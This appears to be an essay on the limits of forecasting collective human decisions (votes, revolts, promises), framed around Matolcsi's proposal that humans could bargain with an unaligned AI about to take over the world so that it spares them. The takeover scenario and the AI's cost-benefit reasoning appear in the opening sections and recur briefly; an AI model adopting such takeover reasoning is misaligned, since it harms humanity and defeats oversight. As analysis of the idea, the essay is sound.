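# How far a superintelligence could predict collective human decisions

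## What it means to predict a collective decision

A collective decision is an outcome that many people's choices produce, or that an institution produces on their behalf, such as a vote, a revolt, a law, or a promise kept or broken. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) traces the hope of forecasting such outcomes scientifically back at least to Newton's time and describes a record full of contradictory claims. Proponents of new methods report accurate forecasts of political conflicts, epidemics and stock prices, while critics answer that expert predictions do no better than chance. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might succeed if human forecasters fail because they are not intelligent enough, but it might do little better than they do if they fail because societies are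 unpredictable.

*You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a case where this could matter. Suppose an AI whose goals differ from humanity's is about to take over the world. In other possible futures, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence instead and spreads through space. Matolcsi proposes that the humans in those futures run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that takes over but leaves its humans alive and free. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to spare Earth, because doing so gives up one planet if it is in the real world but gains ten if it is simulated.

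The offer is worth something only if the future humans would pay. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, doubts they would, because a civilization that owns much of the universe may prefer to spend its planets on other things. Matolcsi replies that some people, himself included, would pay out of their own share. So the AI has to forecast, decades or much longer in advance, what millions of people and their institutions will decide, when most of those people have not been born. How sure it needs to be depends on how much it stands to gain or lose.

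A superintelligence also has to settle which event it is forecasting. It could be forecasting that a majority of humanity votes to pay, or that some faction is willing and able to pay and nobody stops it, which is considerably more likely. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Matolcsi is about which of these the bargain requires.

### A life, an average and an event

People arguing about whether humans are predictable often switch between different things to predict. One is the course of a single person's life. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this. In it, 160 teams of researchers received data on 4,242 American families, with up to 12,942 variables per family covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and tried to predict outcomes such as the child's school grades at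 15. No team predicted them accurately.

The average grade of all those children is very likely easier to predict than one child's grade, because the accidents that push one child up and another down tend to cancel. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, saw a weak form of this effect within individual lives, where measures that combine several survey answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers. Across a whole population the effect can be much larger. *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for large-scale computer modelling of society, lists population growth among the few global trends that allow long-term forecasts, but notes that exact timing in social systems is generally hard to forecast.

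A third kind of target is a collective event, such as the fall of a government. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) points out that regime collapses, market crashes and new social movements involve large parts of society, yet people rarely see them coming. Humanity keeping or breaking a promise is also an event of this kind.

Accuracy in predicting one target does not ensure accuracy in predicting another. A demographer can forecast next year's births closely without knowing which couples will have a child. Predicting an event from an average is difficult because the event often depends on whether a threshold is crossed. A pollster who forecasts 50.5% for "yes" in a referendum where 49.5% vote "yes" is off by only one percentage point but gets the decision wrong. Institutions add other thresholds, such as the number of seats a coalition needs to govern or the number of judges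 a court needs to reach a ruling.

Knowing every individual is not enough to predict a collective decision. *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) argues that in systems with many interacting parts, perfect knowledge of each part need not reveal what happens when the parts interact. But it adds that models built on aggregate quantities often capture the behaviour of the whole, as they do with traffic jams. A modeler might therefore predict individual lives badly and some averages well, or the reverse, and neither result would settle how well it predicts promises.

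Difficulty also varies within each kind of target. Martin and colleagues complain that advocates of forecasting methods cite easy cases as evidence about hard ones, even though predicting a city's flu cases a few days ahead has little in common with predicting a pandemic months ahead. A longer time gap alone makes prediction harder. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, observe that it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than at the third from now. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, explains that over a long interval many shocks occur that no earlier measurement could have recorded. This seriously limits predictions about a promise that falls due in fifty years.

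### Scoring a forecast

"Humanity will keep the promise" is a point forecast. "Humanity will keep the promise with probability 0.9" is a probability forecast, and it is the more useful kind for anyone who has to decide how much to stake on the outcome. The standard way to grade it is the Brier score, which *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) describes as the mean squared error applied to yes-or-no outcomes. Count a kept promise as 1 and a broken one as 0, take the difference between forecast and outcome, and square it:

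- Forecast 0.9, promise kept: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Forecast 0.9, promise broken: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because errors are squared, a forecaster does best by stating the true frequency. Suppose that societies keep promises of a certain kind seven times in ten. Someone who gives 0.7 each time will average 0.21. Someone who rounds up to certainty will average 0.30, because each of the three failures in ten scores a full point.

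A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated forecaster can still be poor at predicting individual events. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model that predicted how widely individual posts would spread on Twitter. On average, its predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly, with an R-squared of about 0.98, but for individual posts the R-squared was about 0.34. The model could be used to identify the kinds of post that tended to spread, but not which posts of those kinds would.

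R-squared compares a model's squared errors with those of a crude guess. Salganik and colleagues use a version they call holdout R-squared, computed on cases that the modelers never saw while building their models:

holdout R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the training average)

A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than guessing the average for everyone, 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the model did worse than that guess. Testing on unseen cases matters because a flexible model can memorize its training data, including the noise, and still predict poorly for new families. The best entry for school grades scored about 0.2, which cuts the squared error by a fifth but the typical error (its square root) by only about a tenth.

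For yes-or-no events, the crude guess is the base rate, the share of past cases in which the event occurred. Without that comparison a raw percentage of correct answers can be badly misleading, as Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps found out in 1884 when he began forecasting tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body, reproduces his record:

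| | Tornado came | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Those forecasts would also have missed all 51 tornadoes, so nobody would have been warned to take shelter.

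It would be a mistake to conclude that Finley knew nothing. Of his 100 warnings 28 came true, while a tornado followed fewer than 1% of his all-clears, so a warning from him carried real information. The yes-or-no format hid it. Scored as if he had been certain each time, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, worse than the 0.018 of the constant "no". Put 28% in place of each warning and 0.9% in place of each all-clear, and the score falls to 0.015, which beats the constant "no" and corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.14 over the base rate. (The exercise flatters him a little, since the probabilities come from the same table that grades them.)

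High accuracy can also be misleading in forecasts of collective decisions. An analyst who always answers "no" when asked whether a stable government will fall this month will nearly always be right, but will be no help in the month it falls. Salganik and colleagues found this pattern in their own contest for rare outcomes such as eviction, where the errors were small for families who kept their homes and large for those who lost them.

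A high R-squared may reflect very little insight. Cantrell and colleagues borrow the idea of skill from meteorology, where it means the improvement over a simple reference forecast. Their best model predicted a teenager's measured height at 15 with an R-squared of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a simple model that used only the child's sex. But when they added the child's height relative to others at age nine, the simple model also reached 0.62, because tall children mostly stay tall. Similarly, in politics, a forecast that a country will have the same constitution next year is accurate nearly everywhere and takes no special talent.

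All these scores require many forecasts. Martin and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably estimate accuracy from isolated predictions, especially ones selected afterwards. A promise by humanity to an AI would be a one-time decision with no exact precedent. The AI could check its calibration only on other decisions, perhaps elections and treaties, and would have to assume that its record there applies to this one.

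### Intelligence, information and the world

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or an arbitrarily large amount of compute, memory and bandwidth, that still has to obey the physical laws of our universe. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a much weaker definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which a superintelligence is an intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. The stronger definition is useful for proving limits, because no weaker system can do what such an ideal modeler cannot. But an actual AI might still fail to predict a decision that the ideal modeler could.

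Matolcsi's AI falls well short of the ideal. It is just smart enough to take over the world, and his terms require it to commit itself before it becomes substantially smarter or better informed. It would therefore have to judge whether humanity would keep its promise using only the abilities and records it had at that early stage.

The definition also helps to separate three reasons for failure that look alike from outside. A forecaster may use the available facts badly, which is a limit of intelligence. Statisticians call the resulting mistakes learning error, and more thought or a better model will correct them. A forecaster may also reason flawlessly but lack a fact that somebody could have collected, such as what a cabinet agreed in private. That is a limit of information, and more thought will not supply the fact. Finally, the outcome may still be open even given everything that anyone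 could learn beforehand, which is a limit of the world. Martin and colleagues contrast the return of a comet with the roll of a die, for which even a perfect forecaster can give only the odds.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to a sufficiently vast intelligence that knew all forces and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson answer that no physical modeler can have such knowledge, since every instrument has finite precision and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement. In some systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they make the forecast useless. It is harder to determine whether human societies are such systems.

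We cannot tell from a poor score which limit produced it. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) reports that researchers offered explanations of all three kinds after the contest that Salganik and colleagues ran: science understands child development poorly, the samples were too small for machine learning, or the outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know when all the avoidable error has been removed, so anyone who calls something "unpredictable" should always state what information they assume is available. This seems right, and it means that neither the failures of human forecasters nor faith in future data can prove whether societies are inherently predictable.

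The modeler's own presence complicates prediction. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that can anticipate everything except how others respond to its deployment. Past data may contain little evidence of those responses, because they begin only after the AI is deployed.

There are three views on how well a superintelligence could predict collective decisions. The first is that a good enough modeler could predict what societies will do, because human forecasters fail mainly from a lack of intelligence and information, and a superintelligence would have far more of both. The second is that collective decisions are predictable only to a low limit, so even flawless reasoning from all obtainable data would often leave the outcome uncertain. The third is that this limit matters less than it appears to,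 because a superintelligence could steer a society towards the decision it wants instead of predicting what the society would decide on its own.

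## The view that societies are predictable to a good enough modeler

This view is much older than computers. Laplace thought an all-knowing intellect could predict human choices along with everything else, because he held that chance is only a name for our ignorance of causes. He also noticed that the number of undeliverable letters at the Paris post office stayed nearly the same from year to year, a regularity anyone could use even though nobody could have said who would next get an address wrong.

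The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet looked for more regularities of this kind. In the 1830s he reported that the number of crimes in France and the mix of weapons murderers used hardly changed from year to year, and he found marriage rates about as steady. He took this to mean that individual free will has almost no effect on the totals, whatever its effect on a single life.

Anyone can forecast a steady total by repeating last year's figure, but many collective decisions depart from the earlier pattern. France overthrew its king in July 1830, in the middle of the period Quetelet was studying, and the steady crime figures showed no sign that this would happen.

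### Forecasting the breaks

Peter Turchin, a biologist who moved from studying animal populations to studying history, tries to forecast periods of social instability. Davies (2023) recounts in *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies* that in 2010 the journal *Nature* asked a range of experts where their fields would be in ten years. Turchin answered that instability in the United States had spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another spike could be due around 2020.

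This answer relies on two cycles. Turchin (2012) looked for them in a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*. Spinney (2012) describes the longer one, which takes two or three centuries, in *Human cycles*. The population grows, labour becomes cheap, and elites multiply until they fight each other for power. The shorter cycle takes about 50 years. One generation revolts, the next lives with the results and avoids conflict, and the third revolts again.

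Turchin also had a model. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes. The trigger may be impossible to predict, but the pressure builds up slowly, and they try to measure it by multiplying three quantities:

- **Mass mobilization potential** rises when wages fall relative to GDP per head, and when more of the population lives in cities or is in its twenties.
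- **Elite mobilization potential** rises when elite incomes fall relative to GDP per head, and when more members of the elite compete for each government job.
- **State fiscal distress** is the national debt relative to GDP, times the share of people who distrust the government.

Because the index is a product, moderate changes compound. If each of the three rises by 20%, the index rises by 73%.

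Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Violent unrest had been declining in these countries for 25 to 40 years, so the forecast did better than extending the trend, which would have got the direction wrong. However, Turchin and Korotayev were evaluating their own side's work, and they concede that such closely connected countries are not independent cases.

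After the pandemic began and people protested a police officer's killing of George Floyd in 2020, several magazines hailed Turchin as a prophet. Davies thinks Turchin "lucked out", since he had only accepted an invitation to speculate at a time when the financial crisis and political polarization were already straining the country. The 50-year cycle is fairly thin evidence for a new American spike. According to the blog post *USA Beware 2020*, Turchin also found such a cycle in Roman and French history, but not in Chinese history. The American case rests on three peaks, and Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the expected peak around 1820 is missing. They also warn against forecasting violence by counting the years since the last outbreak, which the sentence in *Nature* appears to do. They say the forecast came from the model, but Turchin did not publish the details of the American model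 until 2013.

Critics also complain that the forecast is too vague to be proven wrong. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* points out that Turchin's model classes the 1850s to the 1910s, and the 1970s to the present, as eras of instability. Those eras cover more than two thirds of the time since 1850, and they include the 1980s but leave out the 1960s. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama observed that "elite" sometimes means the richest 1%, sometimes the richest 10%, and sometimes anyone with a degree. In *Why Theory Is Important*, Turchin responds to a related charge, that he picked the data series that suited him. He says that his variables all follow from the theory, but that does not help much if the theory leaves open who counts as elite.

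Turchin later made a testable forecast. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* (2017), he predicted that the United States would see more than 100 deadly political events in five years and more than five deaths per million people. If violence did not pass these thresholds by 2025, he wrote, the theory was wrong. In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* (2026), he reports that the number of events has just passed 100 and considers the prediction fulfilled. He does not mention the second threshold, which would require about 1,700 deaths in a country of 340 million. He also notes that individuals instigated most of the recent violence, although in 2017 he had told a reader that political instability means violence by groups.

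This record gives some support to the idea that slow pressures on a society are visible a decade ahead, but much less to the idea that anyone can forecast a particular decision. Jack Goldstone, who first proposed the theory, told Spinney that the approach is useful only for broad trends. The historian Daniel Szechi doubts even that, because the historical records are so patchy. In 1922, for example, a fire during the Irish Civil War destroyed Ireland's whole medieval archive, and greater intelligence will not recover those documents.

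### What large numbers can and cannot do

Quetelet's steady totals have a mathematical explanation, the law of large numbers: the average of many independent choices tends to fall close to its expected value, and closer still as the number of choices grows. Suppose that 100 million people vote in a referendum, and that each of them independently has a 51% chance of voting yes. The standard deviation of the yes share, a measure of how far it typically strays from 51%, is

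√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 0.00005,

or 0.005 percentage points. The expected result is one point above the 50% line, which is 200 standard deviations. "Yes" is certain to win for all practical purposes, even though the modeler can say almost nothing about any single voter.

Everything here depends on the word "independently". If each pair of voters has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

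√(p(1 − p) ÷ n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

With a correlation of 0.0001, knowing how one person voted would be practically no help in predicting how another voted. But 100 million voters form about five quadrillion pairs, and the term in square brackets comes to about 10,000. The standard deviation is therefore 100 times as large, about half a point. The table shows the effect on the one-point cushion, assuming the possible results follow a bell curve.

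| Correlation between two voters | Standard deviation of the yes share | Cushion in standard deviations | Chance that "no" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 points | 200 | effectively zero |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 points | 2 | about 2% |
| 0.001 | 1.6 points | 0.6 | about 26% |

With a correlation of 0.0001 between voters, the country is only as predictable as 10,000 independent voters, and adding another 100 million people would barely change that.

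A correlation this small arises easily. A piece of news in the last week would produce it by shifting everyone's chance of voting yes up or down, typically by half a percentage point. People influencing one another can also produce it.

A defender of the first view can reply that if the correlation comes from shared causes, a modeler who knows those causes can treat the voters as independent again and predict the result with near-certainty. A superintelligence would then need to know the few things that move all the voters at once, and how far each one moves them to within a fraction of a point, but it would not need to simulate 100 million minds.

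### Polls, fundamentals and presidents

American presidential elections are a good place to look for such shared causes. *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Gelman and King, notes that the Democrat Michael Dukakis was at one point 17 points ahead in the 1988 polls but lost by 8. Yet political scientists had forecast the result closely before the main campaign began, using "fundamentals" such as the state of the economy and voters' party loyalties. The table gives the errors that the paper reports, in percentage points of the Democratic share of the two-party vote. Steven Rosenstone made the first two forecasts, and Gelman and King made the third, using only information available in early September.

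| Election | Forecast from fundamentals | National polls at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 1988 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1992 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, Gelman and King (1993) tested explanations for why polls would swing so much if the result is nearly settled. They used over 67,000 individual responses from 49 polls taken during the 1988 campaign. One explanation was that people refuse to answer when their candidate is doing badly. If so, the share of undecided Republicans should have risen when the share of undecided Democrats fell, but the two moved together. Another was that loyal partisans return to their party one group at a time. In that case the number of undecided voters should have fallen during the campaign, but it did not.

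Gelman and King's explanation is that people answer pollsters sincerely but before they have learned much. Dukakis, for instance, looked conservative early on because his last rival for the nomination was the left-wing Jesse Jackson. By election day voters know roughly where the candidates stand, and they vote according to what Gelman and King call their "enlightened preferences". Party conventions fit this account because they contain almost no surprises, so a well-informed voter would have no reason to react to them. Yet from 1964 to 1992, Republican support rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one of the Democratic ones. Gelman and King admit that the evidence is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

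The commentator Nate Silver wrote in 2010 that polls in well-polled races are best treated as a random walk, equally likely to move in either direction. Washington Monthly's *A Non Random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012) objects that the fundamentals often show where the polls will end up. If this is right, much of what looks like noise in a campaign is predictable movement towards that endpoint.

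However, the method is less accurate than the errors in the table suggest. Gelman and King's own 1992 forecast gave Bill Clinton 53.1% of the two-party vote and an 85% chance of winning. Together, those numbers imply a typical error of about three points, ten times the actual error. The forecasters were good, but three results in a row within a third of a point must also have involved luck.

Later forecasts were less lucky. In 2000 the best-known academic models gave Al Gore between about 53% and 60% of the two-party vote. He received 50.3% and lost the presidency in the Electoral College. In 2020 Gelman helped build a forecast for *The Economist* that gave Joe Biden 54% of the two-party vote in Michigan and Wisconsin. Biden got 51% in each, and the forecast made similar errors in Florida, North Carolina and other swing states. Errors that share a cause do not cancel out, even across fifty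 separate state contests.

Polls have not done better. The American Association for Public Opinion Research found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign missed the margin between the candidates by 4.5 points on average, the largest error in 40 years, and that state polls missed it by 5.1. (An error of 4.5 points on the margin is about 2.3 points on one candidate's share.) In 2024 the final national averages had Kamala Harris about one point ahead, and Donald Trump won by about 1.5. Polls underestimated Trump for the third time in a row, even though pollsters had changed their methods after the first.

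A modeler who expects one side to get 51% of the vote, with a typical error of two points, can give that side only about a 69% chance of a majority. The national margin in the US presidential elections of 2000, 2016, 2020 and 2024 was below five points.

Gelman and King also expect fundamentals to fail in primaries, in races with more than two serious candidates, in contests that voters know little about, and wherever one side can far outspend the other, as often happens in referendums. A vote on whether to hand planets to an AI would probably be more like these than like a contest between two familiar parties, because it would raise a new question and voters might have no old loyalties to guide them.

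### How much regularity is left to find

People who doubt that a superintelligence could forecast societies often appeal to chaos, in which tiny errors grow exponentially. In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Since planning requires prediction, they conclude that widespread chaos severely limits what any intelligence can do.

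People who hold the first view reply that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally well to humans, who still predict eclipses, build computers that run for years and carry out plans that take decades. Humans succeeded by finding the regular parts of the world, and sometimes by controlling a chaotic system until it became regular. Chaos would therefore hold a superintelligence to roughly the human level only if humans had already found most of the regularity there is. Nobody has shown this, and it would be awkward to show, because the argument would have to allow for all the progress humans still expect to make.

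This reply works against the general argument from chaos, but it does little to show that votes and revolts are predictable. Humans predicted eclipses well because movements in the sky are very regular. Ptolemy, working with naked-eye observations in the second century, could probably predict a planet's position ten years ahead more reliably than a modern pollster can predict an election ten weeks ahead, even though the pollster has far more data. Some subjects seem to contain less regularity than others, and nobody has proved whether much or little is left to find in politics.

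One sign that little regularity is left to find would be a plateau, where forecasters keep adding data, computing power and new methods but their scores stop improving. Election forecasting shows hints of one. Modelers in the 1980s found regularities that had been neglected. In 1984 Rosenstone used economic and political facts open to everyone and missed the electoral vote count by 48, while the media missed it by 129 on average. Four decades later, errors of two or three points are still common. But there were only 20 presidential elections between 1948 and 2024, and any modeler, however intelligent, would struggle to learn much from 20 cases, so the plateau may reflect scarce data instead of a lack of regularity. A sudden gain by AI forecasters working from the same public facts as human forecasters would be evidence against a plateau.

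A better test is to find many pairs of cases that are identical in everything anyone has measured, and count how often their outcomes differ. If they differ 32% of the time, and the same odds apply in every pair, those odds must be 80 to 20, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. No modeler who relies on those measurements could then be right more than 80% of the time. A modeler with new measurements might still tell the members of a pair apart, so the ceiling applies only to predictions based on the existing ones.

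## The view that collective decisions have a low ceiling of predictability

On this view, a far more intelligent modeler would forecast votes and revolts only a little better than people do. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence can have little room to improve on humans for two different reasons. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly. Other tasks, such as predicting the weather three weeks ahead, have a low ceiling, meaning nothing could do them well. The weather is chaotic, and after about ten days the best simulations do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

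The Brier score shows what a low ceiling does to the value of intelligence. Suppose that an event has a chance p of happening, given all the information a modeler has, and the modeler states the probability f. Its average score will be

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is irreducible error and the second is learning error. Intelligence can remove only the second. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% has an average squared error of 0.22 and a perfect one has 0.21, so perfect reasoning gains almost nothing. If the true chance is 99%, the forecaster who says 60% has an average squared error of 0.16 and the perfect one has 0.01. People who hold the low-ceiling view think that most contested collective decisions are like the 70% case, and that extra data would not make many of them like the 99% case. If they are right, a superintelligence could be far better than humans at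 designing drugs or proving theorems but only slightly better at forecasting a referendum.

Heninger and Johnson can prove that some physical systems have a ceiling of predictability, but they do not claim to have proved this for societies. They think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and they call the larger questions unsolved. They also note that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, we can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though we cannot predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. A forecast that humanity will keep its promise might resemble either the temperature forecast or the rain forecast, so the low-ceiling view needs further arguments about societies.

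### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, offered one such argument. His targets were theories, Marxism among them, that claim to have found the laws of history and to foresee its next stages. The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
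3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that the search for one is a mistake.

The first step is hard to deny, since nuclear weapons changed what states could do and vaccines changed how long people lived. The second step is close to a truism, because anyone who knows exactly what a future discovery will be has already made it. A physicist who wrote down the theory of relativity in 1850 would have made Einstein's discovery herself, 55 years early, rather than predicted it.

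People can still foresee discoveries in outline. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, although his worked quite differently from the real ones. The third step is also too strong, because much of history may not depend on new knowledge. Popper accepted this in his preface, which limits the conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. The blogger naimisha_forest quotes the preface in *Can we predict the future course of history?* and adds that Turchin's kind of work need not fall under that conclusion. A scientific discovery will rarely decide an election next month, but it is much more likely to affect whether a promise due in a few centuries is kept.

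Popper meant his argument to cover machines as well as people. In the same preface he announced a proof that no scientific predictor of any kind can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, though he published the proof only in 1982. Roughly, the reasoning is that if a machine worked out tomorrow's result today, it would have the result today, so the result would no longer be a future one.

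However, the proof is about predicting one's own results, and a superintelligence forecasting humanity would be predicting someone else's. A chemistry teacher can say what her pupils will discover in next week's experiment because she already knows the answer. Similarly, a superintelligence ahead of human science could foresee much of what human scientists would eventually find, and the logical part of Popper's argument does not rule this out.

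A superintelligence that already knew a future discovery might still be wrong about when people would make it. Kanitscheider (1999), in *Humans and Future Communication Systems*, separates Popper's logical point from a second obstacle: new ideas arise partly by accident in people's brains. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored them until several botanists arrived at similar results around 1900. An observer who knew all of modern genetics in 1866 would have struggled to foresee that 34-year delay.

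The logical point applies in full if the modeler knows less than the society it is trying to predict. In Matolcsi's bargain, the civilization that would have to honour the deal has its own superintelligence and would probably know far more than the AI did when it made its commitment. That civilization might have learned something that makes such bargains look foolish or obligatory, and the AI cannot work out which without making the discovery itself. It has to assume that most new knowledge has little effect on whether people keep their bargains.

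Popper's argument allows for probabilistic predictions. An article in Scientific American goes further and denies that we can assign meaningful probabilities to the future of an economy, because doing so requires a complete list of possible outcomes and nobody can list in advance everything an economy might produce. This is a serious problem for predicting the largest industry in 2100, but a less serious one for a question with two answers. An AI can give odds on whether humanity will pay, even though it cannot list every reason people might find for refusing.

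### Hayek, Sunstein and missing data

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein thinks that AI will fail at some predictions mainly because it lacks data. His post on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), begins with a successful algorithm, which predicts which defendants will flee or commit crimes if released before trial. Using the same information as judges, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Yet judges released some of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court, so almost 44% did return. The algorithm outperforms judges across thousands of cases, but it cannot predict with certainty what a particular person will do.

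Sunstein (2024) claims in *The AI Calculation Debate* that no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2014 that Donald Trump would win it in 2016 and 2024. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not to randomness.

Sunstein takes much of this from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because the facts they needed were scattered among millions of people and no one person had them all. One person might know that a machine is idle, and another that a customer would accept a substitute. Market prices let people respond to each other's knowledge without anyone collecting it. Hayek later wrote about complex systems more generally, and according to an introduction to his 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena*, he wanted researchers to predict patterns instead of single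 events. For example, an economist might predict that price controls will cause shortages, but not which shop will run out of bread on a given day.

Sunstein allows that AI will give narrower ranges of probability as it improves. But as The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports, he insists that for some complex phenomena no meaningful narrowing will ever come. His lecture lists five things that algorithms may be unable to foresee or find out:

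- the effects of people on one another;
- the effects of timing, context and mood;
- local facts that only people on the spot know;
- preferences that people hide;
- shocks such as inventions, terrorist attacks and pandemics.

Hidden preferences are one reason revolutions surprise everyone. He expects progress in detecting them, because people may type into a search engine what they would never tell a pollster. But he expects no progress in predicting how people will affect one another. Nobody can know beforehand who will meet whom and what they will say, so the necessary data will never be available.

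Astronomers have no data on where the moon will be next year, but they can calculate it from where the moon is now. Sunstein's last step therefore needs two further claims, that tomorrow's meetings depend on details of today that nobody can measure and that those meetings change the collective result instead of averaging out. The first claim is plausible, but the second may hold for a revolution and fail for the number of marriages in France.

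His diagnosis also suggests that a superintelligence could predict more than his conclusion allows. If the problem is missing data, the ceiling will rise whenever someone collects more, and he concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex phenomena. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* finds a second difficulty in Hayek's work, which is that our models may be so incomplete that even all the data would not yield a full explanation. A superintelligence could write better models, but it could not learn local facts, such as which machine is standing idle, by reasoning alone.

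Company databases now hold many of the facts that were scattered in 1945, but some of the facts that matter do not exist until people have to choose. A voter who has never thought about owing planets to an AI has no opinion on the subject to record. This limits how far computers can weaken Hayek's case, though some people think they already have. *AI and Political Economy*, by Robson and Tosi, quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI can process so much information that it offers the first real alternative to market signals.

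Hayek's argument is weaker against a forecaster than against a planner. A planner has to get millions of separate quantities about right, while someone forecasting a referendum needs only one total. Polls usually come within a few points of the result, even though an electorate's opinions are about as dispersed as knowledge can be.

Doyne Farmer, who studies complex systems at Oxford, gives a more general reply on a University of Chicago podcast: things often look random until people begin to understand them, and then some of them turn out to be predictable. He is right about the history of science, but we cannot infer from it which of today's apparently random things will prove predictable, and people have been trying to understand elections for a long time.

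### Meaning and "social physics"

For Sunstein, the obstacle is missing data. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) think in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* that even complete data would not be enough. They criticize "social physics", the hope of finding universal laws of society like those of nature. An anthill is complex because many simple parts interact, but a human society also depends on what things mean to its members. A nation, a religion or a market lasts only as long as people believe in it. People can also read what researchers write about them and change their behaviour, which can undo any regularity the researchers find. Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. They add that the search for such laws, which has gone on since the French philosopher Auguste Comte in the 19th century, has produced nothing comparable to Newton's laws.

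A promise can change in meaning while its wording stays the same. Since 1868 the US Constitution has promised every person "the equal protection of the laws". In 1896 the Supreme Court held that states could require separate railway carriages for black passengers without breaking this promise. In 1954 it held that separate schools did break it. Someone forecasting in 1896 whether the country would keep its promise would have had to predict how later judges would interpret it. Matolcsi's bargain has the same weakness, because a later civilization could sincerely disagree about whether the AI had left its humans free.

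Törnberg and Uitermark's argument is weaker when it moves from what people can do to what they will do. Shops are crowded just before Christmas even though people know they will be. Prediction also does not require universal laws. People often predict correctly how a friend will take a piece of news by understanding what it will mean to her. A modeler that understood people very well could do the same for strangers.

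Older simulations of society used agents that followed a few fixed rules, while agents built on language models can argue about norms, reinterpret them and persuade each other. Törnberg and Uitermark concede that these newer simulations might begin to capture how people make and remake meaning, but they doubt that anyone can easily check whether the simulated mechanisms match the real ones. The models' training data also includes most published social science, so they may simply reproduce its findings, and it gives some voices and languages far more weight than others. A superintelligence might find ways around these faults of present-day tools, but it would still have to predict how people will settle the meaning of a situation that nobody has yet argued about.

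### Which diplomatic cables became history

The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse it without limit. He argued that even this chronicler could not tell which current events future historians would consider important, because their judgment would depend on later events. In 1618, nobody could have written that the Thirty Years' War had begun.

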